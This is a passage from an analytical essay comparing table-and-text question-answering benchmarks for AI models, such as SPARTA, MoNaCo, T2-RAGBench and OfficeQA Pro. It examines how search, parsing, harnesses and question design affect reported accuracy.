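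The same caution applies to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96% to 97% and to the TeleTables scores, which also come from multiple-choice questions. When Ezzakri and colleagues withheld the tables, one model still got 40.6% of the questions right, counting its most frequent answer in 16 attempts at each question.

### Can finding one cell be harder than answering a whole question?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *NeedleInATable* that finding one cell isn't always easier for a model than answering a question that requires finding several cells and then calculating. They asked models for single cells in 750 tables, either by position ("the 3rd row and 4th column") or by description ("the result on 20 August 1960"). They compared the scores with those on older tests, including WikiTableQuestions; TabFact, in which models judge whether a statement about a table is true; and HiTab, which uses tables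 with nested headings.

| | Cell by position (%) | Cell by description (%) | WikiTableQuestions (%) | TabFact (%) | HiTab (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 68.3 | 83.5 | 65.8 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.9 | 81.0 | 84.2 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 65.7 | 49.9 | 62.8 | 26.1 |

These results only partly support the claim. GPT-4o did worse at finding a described cell than on WikiTableQuestions, but better than on the other two tests. As expected, Llama did better at finding described cells than on any of the older tests.

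The fairest comparison uses only WikiTableQuestions tables in Markdown. On those, GPT-4o found the described cell 61.5% of the time but answered 83.5% of the original questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1 found the cell 81.0% of the time and answered 84.2% of the questions correctly.

A model may score well on WikiTableQuestions by taking shortcuts. The tables come from Wikipedia, so the model may remember who won a race without reading the table, or may have seen the test questions in training. The questions also cover only some of the cells. Wang and colleagues found that models, including GPT-4o, read the first and last rows better than the middle ones, so a test whose answers are mostly in those rows would overstate how well a model reads the rest.

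Wang and colleagues suggest that models may use shortcuts or leaked questions, but they did not test this. Changing a value in the table and asking again would be one way to test it, because a model relying on memory would still give its original answer.

The score may also underestimate how well GPT-4o finds cells. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, and Wang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-4o settled on the right cell after several attempts. Yet it scored only 68.3% when tested on a sample of these questions. Its answers may vary between attempts, or the scoring may reject some correct ones. GPT-4o also found described cells more often in tables with nested headings (about 82%) than in plain ones (about 63%), which would be strange if misreading tables were the main problem.

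In tables with nested headings, DeepSeek-R1 found 72.4% of cells by position in Markdown but only 9.6% in HTML. It found cells by description about equally well in both formats, so it could read the HTML. More likely, the model and the answer key counted columns differently, because a merged cell appears only once in HTML but covers several columns.

Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 12,000 examples of finding cells and related tasks. Its average score on four older table tests rose from 48.4% to 65.4%, which they take as evidence that other table skills depend on finding cells. But its average score for finding cells barely changed, from 36.0% to 37.4%. The training examples included step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4o, and learning to reason this way could explain the improvement on the older tests.

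A component score that is too low can hide a real loss from combining steps. If GPT-4o finds the right cell 68% of the time and calculates correctly 95% of the time, the product baseline is 65%. If it then answered 80% of the compound questions correctly, it would seem to gain 15 points from combining the steps. But if its true accuracy at finding cells were 95%, the baseline would be 90%, and it would be losing 10 points.

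### How much easy tables can explain

Easy test tables can account for a substantial part of the overstatement even without a composition gap. Suppose a buyer tests Qwen3-32B on small tables like those in TeleTables, where it scored 100%, and assumes it gets 95% of calculations right. Multiplying the two rates, the buyer would expect it to answer 95% of compound questions correctly. On large tables, where it scored 88%, the same multiplication gives about 84%, so harder tables would account for 11 points of the shortfall.

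The 88% gives only a rough estimate of the loss from reading alone. It includes questions that require counting, comparing or applying several criteria, so the loss from reading may be smaller. The loss could also be larger for tables with more notes, missing values or free text. Measuring it would require asking component questions about the same tables as the compound questions, in the same format.

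A table test can also mislead a buyer about which model is better. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B beat Mixtral 8x22B on WikiTableQuestions, 0.80 to 0.67. On TabFact, which also uses Wikipedia tables, Mixtral won 0.74 to 0.55, and Llama did little better than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

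## What happens when a question joins tables with text

A model that read every table perfectly could still fail the Alder question, because only document B identifies North as the segment that Birch bought. Since 2020, researchers have built tests that join tables with text. Models do much worse on some of these tests than on simpler ones, but this alone does not show that joining tables with text is the cause.

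### HybridQA, OTT-QA and MultiHiertt

*HybridQA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2020) contains about 70,000 questions on 13,000 small Wikipedia tables. Many of their cells link to other Wikipedia pages, and the opening sentences of those pages serve as the text. Paid workers wrote questions that need both the table and the text, and most take two or three hops. In the most common pattern, a clue in one passage picks out a row of the table, and another cell in that row leads to the passage with the answer.

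It is easy to write a question that seems to need both a table and text but can be answered from only one of them. For example, one table lists the athletes who carried Burma's flag at successive Olympics. A question about the birth date of the runner who carried it in 2012 seems to need the table, but only one flag bearer was a runner, so a reader can identify him from the passages alone. Five graduate students looked for such questions and rejected them. Chen and colleagues also tested programs on the questions. A program limited to tables got 8% of the answers exactly right, one limited to passages got 19%, and one that used both got 44%, compared with 88% for people.

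The program that used both tables and text works in four stages. The first links the question to table cells and the last extracts the answer. Chen and colleagues multiply the stages' accuracies (87.4%, 87.9%, 89.2% and 61.9%) and get about 42%, close to the program's overall score. They seem to have measured each stage only on questions where the earlier stages had succeeded. If so, the product is the share of questions on which all four stages succeeded, and it would be close to the overall score even if combining the stages caused extra errors. A true product baseline would need each stage's accuracy on all the questions, with the correct input supplied.

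In *Open Question Answering over Tables and Text* (2020), Chen, Chang and colleagues built OTT-QA from HybridQA and added retrieval, so a system has to find the evidence among more than 400,000 tables and 5 million passages. They reworded the questions to make sense without the table and added some about new tables. According to *Reasoning over Hybrid Chain for Table-and-Text Open Domain QA* (2022), 13% of the questions take one hop, 57% take two and the rest take more. The program built for HybridQA answered 43% of the questions exactly right when given the correct table and links, but less than 10% when it had to rely on a search.

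*MultiHiertt* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) has 10,440 questions about the annual reports of S&P 500 companies, so its questions are the most like the one about Alder. Each document has about four tables, mostly with nested headings, and 1,650 words of text on average. Nearly half of the questions need both text and tables, and the questions that involve a calculation take 2.47 steps on average.

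To answer one question in the benchmark, a model must find how much sales rose in 2018 in the segment that had the most funding in 2017. One table shows that this segment was Aerospace Systems, with $9,560 million in funding. A second table lists the segment's sales of products and services in both years, and together they rose by (11,087 − 10,064) + (2,009 − 2,067), or $965 million. This question needs two tables but no text. The best model in 2022 scored 38 F1 on the benchmark, and human experts scored 87.

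### How SPARTA makes its questions

People wrote nearly all of these questions by hand, which is slow and gets harder as tables grow and questions need more hops. *SPARTA*, from February 2026, automates most of the work. Its questions are about basketball, films and medical records.

The SPARTA team first put the facts from text and tables into one database. For basketball, the tables include players' positions, salaries and awards, and the text consists of game reports. Earlier researchers had matched these reports with tables of the statistics in them. For films and medical records, the team started with tables and used fixed templates to turn some of them into text. The database therefore holds every fact in table form, but a model taking the test sees some of them only as text.

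Next, a language model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. To add a hop, it nests one query inside another, so that the outer one depends on the inner one's result. It writes the inner query first and runs the whole query after each addition. If the query returns nothing, a program identifies the condition responsible and the model rewrites it, for example by lowering a salary threshold from $800,000 to $600,000. Another model then turns the finished query into a question, and the query's result becomes the reference answer. Three graduate students checked and corrected the questions.

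Here is one of the queries in simplified form:

```
SELECT player FROM game_statistics
WHERE player IN
      (SELECT player FROM player_details
       WHERE position = 'Point Guard'
         AND drafted BETWEEN 2000 AND 2005)
  AND three_pointers > 4
  AND field_goals > 8
  AND steals > 1
```

The inner query lists the point guards drafted from 2000 to 2005. The outer query keeps those who, in a single game, made more than four three-pointers and more than eight field goals and had more than one steal. The answer is Chris Paul. A model gets the positions and draft years in a table but has to find the game statistics in written reports. In the Alder question, by contrast, the text identifies the segment and the table supplies the numbers.

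SPARTA counts this question as having one hop, because its query contains one inner query. By that count, 45.5% of the questions in the benchmark have no hops. One of these asks who won the basketball league's most valuable player award in 1986, which takes a single lookup. The average scores therefore cover many questions that are not multi-hop.

### GPT-5's scores on SPARTA

SPARTA tested two systems that had done well on HybridQA. ODYSSEY links table cells and passages into a network that a language model follows to the answer. HProPro has the model write a program that computes the answer. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5 and received the correct tables and passages.

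| F1 with evidence supplied | ODYSSEY | HProPro |
|---|---|---|
| HybridQA | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| SPARTA, average | 35.6 | 40.4 |
| SPARTA, basketball | 28.4 | 33.1 |
| SPARTA, films | 24.2 | 47.1 |
| SPARTA, medical records | 54.2 | 41.0 |

HProPro and ODYSSEY are only 1 point apart on HybridQA, but HProPro is 23 points ahead on films and ODYSSEY is 13 points ahead on medical records, so HybridQA scores alone are a poor basis for choosing between them. Table size probably explains part of the difference. The film tables average about 10,000 rows, which a program can process as easily as ten, while the medical tables have at most 200.

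When systems also had to find the evidence, the best one on SPARTA, GPT-5 with HProPro, averaged 22.6 F1. A reader trained specially for OTT-QA scored only 11.6 on SPARTA, although it had beaten GPT-5 with HProPro on OTT-QA by 65.2 to 56.0. Someone choosing between the two by OTT-QA score would have picked the worse one for SPARTA's questions.

Much of the drop in scores from HybridQA to SPARTA may have causes other than joining tables and text. HybridQA's tables are small, averaging about 16 rows. Only about 1% of its answers require a calculation, whereas half of SPARTA's queries count, average or otherwise summarize values. ODYSSEY and HProPro were also designed for questions about one table, and the SPARTA team changed them only slightly to handle several. GPT-5's training data may include HybridQA, which has been public since 2020. The SPARTA team also found errors in 21 of the 100 HybridQA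 questions it checked, so the HybridQA scores are not exact.

Awkward wording doesn't seem to be the problem, since HProPro's score only went from 45.2 to 45.0 when people rephrased 100 of the SPARTA questions. The underlying model matters much more. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, both systems averaged about 20 F1. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the best current models may well score higher.

The team also varied the queries' breadth, which is the number of inner queries side by side, and their depth, which is the number of nested levels. Compared with a single inner query, three side by side reduced F1 by 25.2% for HProPro and 27.5% for ODYSSEY. Three nested levels reduced it by 47.2% and 49.9%, respectively.

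Ordinary accumulation of errors could explain why scores fall with depth. If each extra level independently reduced a system's score to 71% to 73% of its previous value, two extra levels would reduce it to 50% to 53% of its original value, which matches the observed drop.

### Questions with and without text

A more useful comparison is between SPARTA questions that need only tables and those that need both tables and text, because the systems, model and database are the same for both.

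| F1 with GPT-5 | Tables only | Tables and text | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HProPro | 45.2 | 16.3 | 28.9 points (64%) |
| ODYSSEY | 39.2 | 28.6 | 10.6 points (27%) |

(The paper gives ODYSSEY's fall as 23.0% and calls it the steeper of the two, but its own scores give 27%, which is much less than HProPro's 64%.)

Both systems use GPT-5, but HProPro loses almost three times as many points. Much of its loss must come from how it uses the model rather than from a general inability of GPT-5 to join tables with text. A program can filter a column of numbers exactly, but when the numbers are in a game report, it first has to extract them from the sentences. HProPro may be weaker at that step. A buyer who tested both systems only on tables would choose HProPro, which is the worse system for questions that also need text.

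Some of the errors are simple misreadings. One report said the Denver Nuggets held Sacramento to 37% shooting, and a system gave 37% as the Nuggets' own shooting percentage. The system might well have made the same mistake on a question about that sentence alone, with no table.

SPARTA also doesn't match the two groups of questions for difficulty. A question that needs tables and text must draw on at least two sources, while a table-only question can be a single lookup. In the basketball database, the game reports account for about 65,000 rows of facts and the tables for about 20,000, so there may be far more material to search in the text. The two groups may also require different operations. HProPro averaged 40.4 overall but only 27.1 on questions that require grouping and 21.4 on those that require sorting or picking the top few results. If such questions are more common in the table-and-text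 group, they would lower its score even if the text didn't make them harder.

There is also no score for questions that need only text. If we treat F1 as accuracy and suppose that HProPro scored 36% on those questions, multiplying by its 45.2% on tables gives 16.3%, which is its score on questions that need both. Poor reading of text could then explain the whole drop. If it scored 80% on text, the product would be 36%, leaving 20 points of the drop unexplained.

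None of these drops in score is a composition gap, because SPARTA does not include component questions. The comparison with HybridQA is between two different tests, and the comparison of questions with and without text is between two different sets of questions.

The missing test would be fairly easy to add to SPARTA, since every inner query already has its own result. For the Chris Paul question, a tester could first ask which point guards were drafted from 2000 to 2005. In a separate question, the tester could name those players and ask which of them had a game with the required statistics.

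A tester could also use the database to measure the effect of text directly, by asking the same question twice and supplying the game statistics once as written reports and once as a table. The facts and the hops would be the same, so a difference in accuracy would show how much harder the facts are to use as text.

### More hops do not always make a question harder

SPARTA's results show that difficulty depends on how the hops are arranged as well as how many there are. Three inner queries side by side and three nested inside one another both count as three hops, but the nested arrangement lowers the systems' scores by nearly twice as much.

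Xiang, Han and Ding (March 2026) found in *BRIDGE* that hop count had even less effect. They used language models to write and filter 11,857 questions about 262 computer science papers. Most of the questions require combining text, tables or figures. Another model, Qwen-Plus, graded the answers from 0 to 5.

| Average grade (out of 5) | One hop | Two hops | Three or more hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 3.69 | 4.43 | 4.42 |
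| Gemini 3 | 2.89 | 4.00 | 4.02 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.95 | 4.20 | 4.19 |
| Qwen3 | 2.65 | 3.42 | 3.72 |

For the three best models, two-hop questions were about as hard as those with three or more hops. Answers to one-hop questions got the lowest grades, but these questions made up only about 2% of those that ChatGPT-5 answered. The filter was supposed to remove questions with a one-hop shortcut, so the few that remained may be unusual.

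The type of question, the type of evidence and its location in the paper mattered more. ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.77 on questions about causes but 3.69 on comparisons, which mostly involve numbers. It averaged 4.63 when the main evidence was text and 4.10 when it was a table, and Gemini 3's average fell further, from 4.25 to 3.37. Grades also fell when the evidence was deeper in the paper. ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.69 when the last piece of evidence was on the first two pages and 3.88 when it was on pages 11 to 20.

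These results do not show that extra hops are harmless. The grades are not percentages of correct answers, and a model may still get a good grade for a long explanation that is only partly right. The questions in each group also differ in more than the number of hops. Some questions labelled as having three hops may need fewer, as with many of the HotpotQA questions that Min and colleagues examined. Xiang and colleagues had a language model check for such shortcuts, but it may have missed some.

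In SPARTA, by contrast, each level works on the result of the level below, so a player the system misses early may also be missing from the final answer. The Alder question is more like this, since everything after the first hop depends on picking the right segment.

### Questions that need dozens of pages

Some questions are hard mainly because they need so many facts. For *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025), paid workers wrote 1,315 questions that someone such as a history professor or an amateur cook might ask. One is whether left-wing parties in European countries are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. The answer depends on facts from 719 Wikipedia pages. The questions need 43 pages on average, with a median of 12. About two thirds of the pieces of evidence are tables, and most of the rest are sentences.

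With all the correct evidence in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 58.7 F1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 58.8, only 10 to 11 points higher than without any documents. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, scored 61.2 without documents, the best of 15 models, but answered only 38.7% of the questions perfectly. Wolfson and colleagues did not test o3 with the evidence supplied.

An accumulation of small errors could explain low scores here too. Wolfson and colleagues split each question into smaller ones, with an average of 66.5 per question and a median of 23. A model that had a 99% chance of getting each smaller question right, independently of the others, would get all 23 right in 79% of cases and all 66 or 67 right in about 51%. But one mistake doesn't always make the final answer wrong. For example, getting one party leader's gender wrong, out of hundreds, would probably not change the comparison between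 left and right.

All the models did worse on questions that needed more pages, although o3 and GPT-5 held up better than the others beyond about 20 pages. The models answered without documents in this comparison, so the results reflect what they remember as well as how they combine facts.

Unlike SPARTA, MoNaCo includes component questions, about 90,000 in all, most of them with answers and evidence. Wolfson and colleagues separately tested two models on only the 8,549 component questions whose answers are lists, and the models had to answer from memory. GPT-4o named 61% of the correct items when there were two to five, but only 28% when there were 101 to 500. An incomplete list at an early step can therefore explain many wrong final answers, at least when a model has no documents.

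*SportReason* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 3,000 sports questions with numerical answers. Two fifths combine one or more tables with several passages. Feng and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly when given the evidence, so its score with evidence is close to 100% by design. The test therefore can't show how hard such questions are when the evidence is supplied.

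This selection makes later failures easier to interpret. If Gemini 2.5 Flash fails one of the questions after a search, the search probably missed something or returned distracting material, though the model may have answered correctly by luck the first time. Feng and colleagues examined 150 errors and attributed about 70% to missing evidence, 25% to faulty reasoning from the right evidence and 5% to the format of the answer. They do not say which models made the errors, so some of the faulty reasoning may come from the weaker models they tested.

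The best search program found 90% of the necessary evidence for questions about a single table, but only 17.5% for questions that joined a table with several passages. However, the single-table questions come from a different dataset and each needs only one item of evidence, so adding text can't account for the whole difference.

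## What happens when the model must also find the figures

Most of the tests described so far gave the model the documents it needed. An analyst who asks about North's growth is more likely to have a folder of annual reports, in which the model must first find Alder's table and document B. On SPARTA, GPT-5 with HProPro averaged 40.4 F1 when given the evidence and 22.6 when it had to search for it.

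Researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses by having to find the figures itself. They ask it the same questions twice, once with the right pages supplied (oracle evidence) and once with a collection of documents to search. If accuracy falls only as far as the failed searches predict, the loss comes from search errors adding to the errors the model makes even with the right pages.

### One page among thousands

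Strich, Isgorur and colleagues made this comparison in *T2-RAGBench*, using 23,088 questions about company finances. They took the questions from three older datasets that pair each question with the page that answers it. Many of these questions are useless for testing search, because a question like "What was revenue in 2019?" has a different answer for every company, so they had Llama 3.3 70B add details such as the company's name and the year. Financial experts checked a sample and judged that about 12% of the original questions had a single correct answer without the page, compared with over 90% of the reworded ones.

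For each question, a search program chose three documents from a collection of roughly 1,800 to 2,800. A document here is about a page long and contains text and a table. Two models then answered:

| | Llama 3.3 70B (%) | QwQ-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Search by meaning | 35.8 | 35.2 |
| Search by meaning and exact words | 40.9 | 41.0 |
| Right document supplied | 72.7 | 73.7 |

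The better search method put the right document among its three in 49.4% of cases. Suppose Llama answers 72.7% of those questions correctly and 5.1% of the others from memory. It would then score 0.494 × 72.7 + 0.506 × 5.1, or 38.5%, which is slightly below its actual 40.9%. Failed searches therefore account for the whole drop, with no sign that the irrelevant documents caused further mistakes. (A small loss could still be hidden if the documents that are easiest to find are also the easiest to read.)

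The program found the right document more often when it searched short summaries instead of the documents themselves, 46.4% of the time against 39.8% for the basic search. But when Llama also had to answer from the summaries, its accuracy fell from 35.8% to 22.2%, because the summaries left out figures needed for the answers. When the program searched the summaries but gave Llama the full documents, Llama scored 39.5%.

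Even when given the right document, both models missed more than a quarter of the questions. Strich and colleagues examined 1,583 of these errors, which came mostly from wrong arithmetic, misread tables and unnecessary reasoning. About 11% came from unclear questions or from the rewording, which sometimes asked for a percentage when the reference answer was an amount. The scoring, however, is generous. It accepts answers within 1% of the reference and ignores the sign and any factor of ten, so for the Alder question it would accept 2.6% and −26% as well as 26%.

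### Searching a whole annual report

A complete annual report is far longer than these documents, and an answer can depend on several of its pages. In *Document-Level Numerical Reasoning across Single and Multiple Tables in Financial Reports*, Wang, Wang and Chen (2026) tested models on 1,456 reports from S&P 500 companies, averaging about 130,000 tokens each. Their dataset, FinLongDocQA, has 7,527 questions.

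One question asks for a company's debt service coverage ratio, which is its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization divided by its interest and debt repayments. The report gives operating income of $17 million on page 50, depreciation and amortization of $118 million on page 51, interest of $11 million on page 31 and repayments of zero on page 34. The answer is (17 + 118) / (11 + 0), or 12.27. The arithmetic is easy, but the question doesn't name any of the four figures, so the model needs the formula before it can search for them.

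GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions, along with short programs that calculate the answers. Wang and colleagues removed questions that a single table could answer and those with faulty calculations, and two reviewers checked the rest. They then tested four models, three of which are shown here:

| Exact match (%) | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
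| Report in the prompt | 7.9 | 13.5 | 17.8 |
| One search, 30 pages | 19.1 | 27.7 | 33.0 |
| Repeated searches | 21.0 | 31.1 | 41.3 |

All three models did much better with 30 selected pages than with the report itself. The comparison is not quite fair, because Wang and colleagues cut off reports that exceeded a model's input limit. More pages are not always better. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 19.1% to 16.6% when one search returned 75 pages instead of 30.

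The last row uses an agent, a model that can act repeatedly, for example by searching and then deciding what to search for next. Wang and colleagues gave the model three roles. In the first, it writes a formula and lists the figures to find. In the second, it calculates. In the third, it checks whether anything is missing and, if so, starts another round. For the coverage ratio, the first search found only the interest. The model then broke earnings down into operating income plus depreciation and amortization, and found both. A third search found the repayments.

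The agent's advantage may be smaller than it looks. When small numerical differences are accepted, repeated searches raised Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 41.9% to 43.5%. Many of the extra exact matches may therefore be answers that a single search had already got nearly right.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the agent's errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| The search missed at least one necessary page | 62 |
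| The model had the right pages but used another | 19 |
| The model took a wrong value from the right page | 11 |
| The model calculated wrongly or used a wrong formula | 8 |

If these shares hold for Gemini 3 Flash, which missed 58.7% of the questions, failed searches account for about 36 percentage points and other errors for about 22. Perfect search would probably raise its accuracy by less than 36 points, because the model would get some of those questions wrong even with the right pages.

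At least one of the calculation errors is debatable. When asked for a company's cash conversion ratio, the model subtracted 183 from 640, divided the result by 783 and answered 0.58. The reference answer is 0.82, which is what 640 / 783 gives. Analysts define this ratio in more than one way, and Wang and colleagues had removed formulas from the questions to keep them from being too easy.

With repeated searches, Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 44.0% of the questions that need at most one table, 37.0% of those that need two and 35.5% of those that need three or more. The last group has only 110 questions, so the 1.5-point gap between the last two groups could easily be due to chance.

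The 7-point drop from one table to two is not a composition gap, because every question needs at least two pages, so even a question with one table usually combines it with text. Each additional table is also something the search can miss. The best search method found only 62% of the necessary pages in its top 30 results. If it finds each page independently, it will find both pages for a two-page question 39% of the time.

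### OfficeQA Pro's questions about the US Treasury

Many organizations keep decades of documents, and a question may not say which one to open. In late 2025, Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA* presented 246 questions about the US Treasury Bulletins, a series of financial reports that began in 1939. The archive has about 89,000 pages, and everything before 1996 is scanned paper. Databricks, a software company, sells both the parser and the agent it credits with the largest improvements on these tests.

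*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, March 2026) presents a harder version with 133 of the questions. It leaves out the 113 that two earlier agents, based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both answered correctly, so the low scores on this version are partly a result of selection, as with OracleLadder.

In one question, the model must calculate the difference between US defense spending in 1940 and 1953, corrected for inflation. To do this, it has to add up monthly figures from two bulletins and find a price index on the web. Of the 133 questions, 62% need math beyond basic arithmetic, such as fitting a line to a series, and 22% need a figure from outside the archive. One person wrote each question, and a second person had to reach the same answer from the same pages.

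Without documents, three leading models of early 2026 each answered fewer than 3% of the questions exactly, but 17% to 24% of their answers were within 5% of the correct figure. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues then ran the models as agents that could search files, use the web and run code. The agents worked either with the original PDFs or with text and tables that Databricks' parser had extracted from them.

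| Exact answers (%) | Archive, PDFs | Archive, parsed | Right pages, PDFs | Right pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 46.6 |
| Average | 34.1 | 46.6 | 51.6 | 59.6 |

With 133 questions, a score near 50% could be off by about 8 points in either direction, so small differences mean little. The averages still give a rough idea of how much each kind of help raises scores. Supplying the right pages adds 17.5 points, parsing adds 12.5, and the two together add 25.6. Even with the right pages in readable form, the agents miss about 40% of the questions on average.

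Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 46.6% of these questions correctly when given the right pages in parsed form, and 18.1% when it had to search the PDFs. It answered 96% to 97% of the multiple-choice questions about databases in TQA-Bench. Much of that difference probably arises because TQA-Bench's questions are easier and come with answer options. Even so, a buyer who relied on simpler tests like TQA-Bench would greatly overestimate how well the model does this kind of work.

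People find the questions hard too. Three of the people who had helped write the benchmark answered 30 questions from the full set of 246, none of which they had written or reviewed themselves. Using the PDFs, they did worse than the agents:

| PDFs, 30 questions | People (%) | Agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 34.6 | 50.0 |
| Right pages | 51.1 | 71.1 |

Scores fell by 16.5 points for people and 21.1 for agents when they had to search for the figures. People took 31 minutes per question when searching the archive, twice as long as the agents. People often picked a figure with nearly the right name, such as "public debt securities" instead of "interest-bearing public debt", or gave the answer in trillions when the question asked for millions. In AgentCoMa, by contrast, people did better on compound questions than all 61 downloadable models. Low scores on OfficeQA Pro are therefore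 weaker evidence than AgentCoMa's results that only models have trouble combining steps.

### What better parsing repairs

Parsing means turning a page into text and tables that a program can use. A parser that reads 508 as 608, or shifts a column so that figures end up under the wrong heading, can make an answer wrong even if the model does everything else correctly.

Scans also make search harder. A program can search 89,000 pages of text for the words "national defense" within seconds, but it can't do that with scans, so the GPT-5.4 agent ran text recognition on the PDFs page by page. With parsed documents, the agents' average time per question fell from 23.6 to 3.9 minutes.

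This may explain why parsing helps more when a model has to search. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 16.1% from parsing in their summary, but that figure matches only the runs in which the agents already had the right pages. When the agents had to search the whole archive, parsing raised the average score from 34.1% to 46.6%, a relative gain of 37%.

Accuracy also depends on the parser. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared three parsers using their own agent and the same three models, which averaged 50.4% with Databricks' parser, 38.4% with the open-source Docling and 31.1% with the commercial unstructured.io. Databricks sells the parser that did best, so an outside test would be more convincing. Whether the parsed tables were in HTML or Markdown made little difference. Seven of eleven models did better with HTML, but the average was slightly higher with Markdown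 (43.5% against 43.1%), mainly because Claude Opus 4.5 did 9 points better with Markdown.

A good parser still leaves some problems. The parsed documents in these tests contained no charts, and parsers sometimes lose footnotes and subheadings. If a parser dropped the note under Alder's table, a model would calculate 20% from a page that looked complete. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues put the failure rate from parsing errors at 40% to 50% for agents that used PDFs. Databricks' parser recovered only 12.5 points on average, so either it also makes many such errors or the agents would have failed some of those questions anyway.

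### What code and the harness repair

A model that can run code can use a program to do the arithmetic. One way to estimate the benefit is to compare the agents with the same models answering in a single call, without code. In both cases, the models had the right pages in parsed form and could search the web.

| Right pages, parsed | Single call (%) | Agent with code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1 | 66.9 |
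| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.4 | 46.6 |

When run as agents with code instead of in single calls, Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 10 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 10. The agents differ from the single calls in other ways too, so these figures don't measure the effect of code alone, but they show that adding tools doesn't always help.

Code carries out the chosen formula exactly, even when it is the wrong one. When the agents had the right pages in parsed form, most of their remaining errors came from rounding too early or from using the wrong formula on the harder statistical questions. For example, an agent may calculate the sample variance when the question calls for the population variance. For the numbers 10, 12 and 14, the squared distances from the average add up to 8. The population variance divides this by 3 and gives 2.67, while the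 sample variance divides it by 2 and gives 4.

Gemini's loss may be due to its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, documents and instructions. When it had to search the whole parsed archive, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.3% in Google's own harness and 42.9% in the one that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built. Switching to their harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 54.1% to 57.1% and lowered GPT-5.4's from 56.4% to 51.1%. A score on this kind of test therefore measures the model and its harness together, and part of it may not carry over to a buyer's own software.

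The search tool is also part of the harness. Many companies use vector search, which cuts documents into pieces and finds those closest in meaning to the question. In OfficeQA Pro, vector search often returned the middle of a table without its headings. The three models averaged 37.1% with vector search and 50.4% when they searched the files for exact words. Labelling each piece with the bulletin's date, the page header and the table's title raised the vector search average to 44.3%. Combining the labelled pieces with the word search gave 50.1%, no better than the word search alone. The combination was cheaper for two of the three models.

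A harness can also run the model several times and choose the most common answer. This helped a little, mostly for weaker agents, whose answers varied more from run to run. It can't help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

### Figures that later documents revise

In the Alder example, an asterisk shows that the company has restated the 2023 figure. The Treasury's revisions are harder to notice because they appear only in later bulletins. A model has to keep searching after it has found what looks like the answer to find out whether the figure is still current.

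Agents often fail to use the latest revision of a figure, even though their instructions tell them to do so and not to rely on the first match. Databricks reports that one agent, asked for the sum of certain government-held debt over fiscal years 2005 to 2009, used figures from the June 2010 bulletin instead of the revised ones in the September issue. Its answer was off by $21 million, or 0.01%. In another case, an agent used fiscal-year figures for a question about calendar years, and its answer was off by 31.6%. Exact scoring treats the two mistakes alike, although most users would care only about the second.

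When Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tried to make agents check for revisions, the agents often repeated the same searches. As the gathered text filled the context window, they lost track of results they had already confirmed and used approximations instead. Of the failures in these tests, this is the closest to what the strong reading of premise 3 predicts, since an agent finds a figure correctly and then loses it because of its other work. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues do not say how often this happened.

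### OfficeQA Pro V2

Models can improve on a public test in ways that don't carry over to other documents. In summer 2026, Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* presented 90 new questions about a different Treasury archive, which holds about 120,000 pages of federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. The oldest pages use the long "s", which looks like an "f", and write "do." for "ditto". AI agents drafted most of the material this time. One agent searched the archive and wrote each question, others tried to solve it independently, and people reviewed the questions that passed.

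One of the questions is about Medicare spending in the fiscal years 1990 to 1994. The model has to fit a straight line to the five annual figures and report its slope, which is the estimated average increase per year. Here is how that works with invented figures, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Distance from 1992 | Spending | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −2 | 100,000 | −200,000 |
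| 1991 | −1 | 110,000 | −110,000 |
| 1992 | 0 | 120,000 | 0 |
| 1993 | 1 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| 1994 | 2 | 150,000 | 300,000 |

The products add up to 130,000. The squares of the distances (4, 1, 0, 1 and 4) add up to 10. The slope is 130,000 / 10, so spending rose by an estimated $13,000 million per year.

A program can do this calculation instantly, but filling in the third column is difficult because the figures are in separate annual reports. Each report also revises the previous year's figure, and the question requires the revised figures. For example, the 1990 report might put that year's spending at 104,000 and the 1991 report might correct it to 100,000. A model that uses the original figure gets a slope of 12,200, which is wrong by 6%. If a model gets each figure right 95% of the time, the product baseline for getting all five right is 77%.

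Some mistakes don't change the answer, though. The distance for 1992 is zero, so a model could misread that year's spending completely and still report the correct slope. A tester who checked only final answers would miss the error and overestimate how well the model reads these tables.

Databricks first tested models in their makers' harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and then in Genie, its own agent. It reports averages for two groups of models, which should not be mixed:

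| | Makers' harnesses (%) | Genie (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 26.0 | 50.0 | 24.0 |
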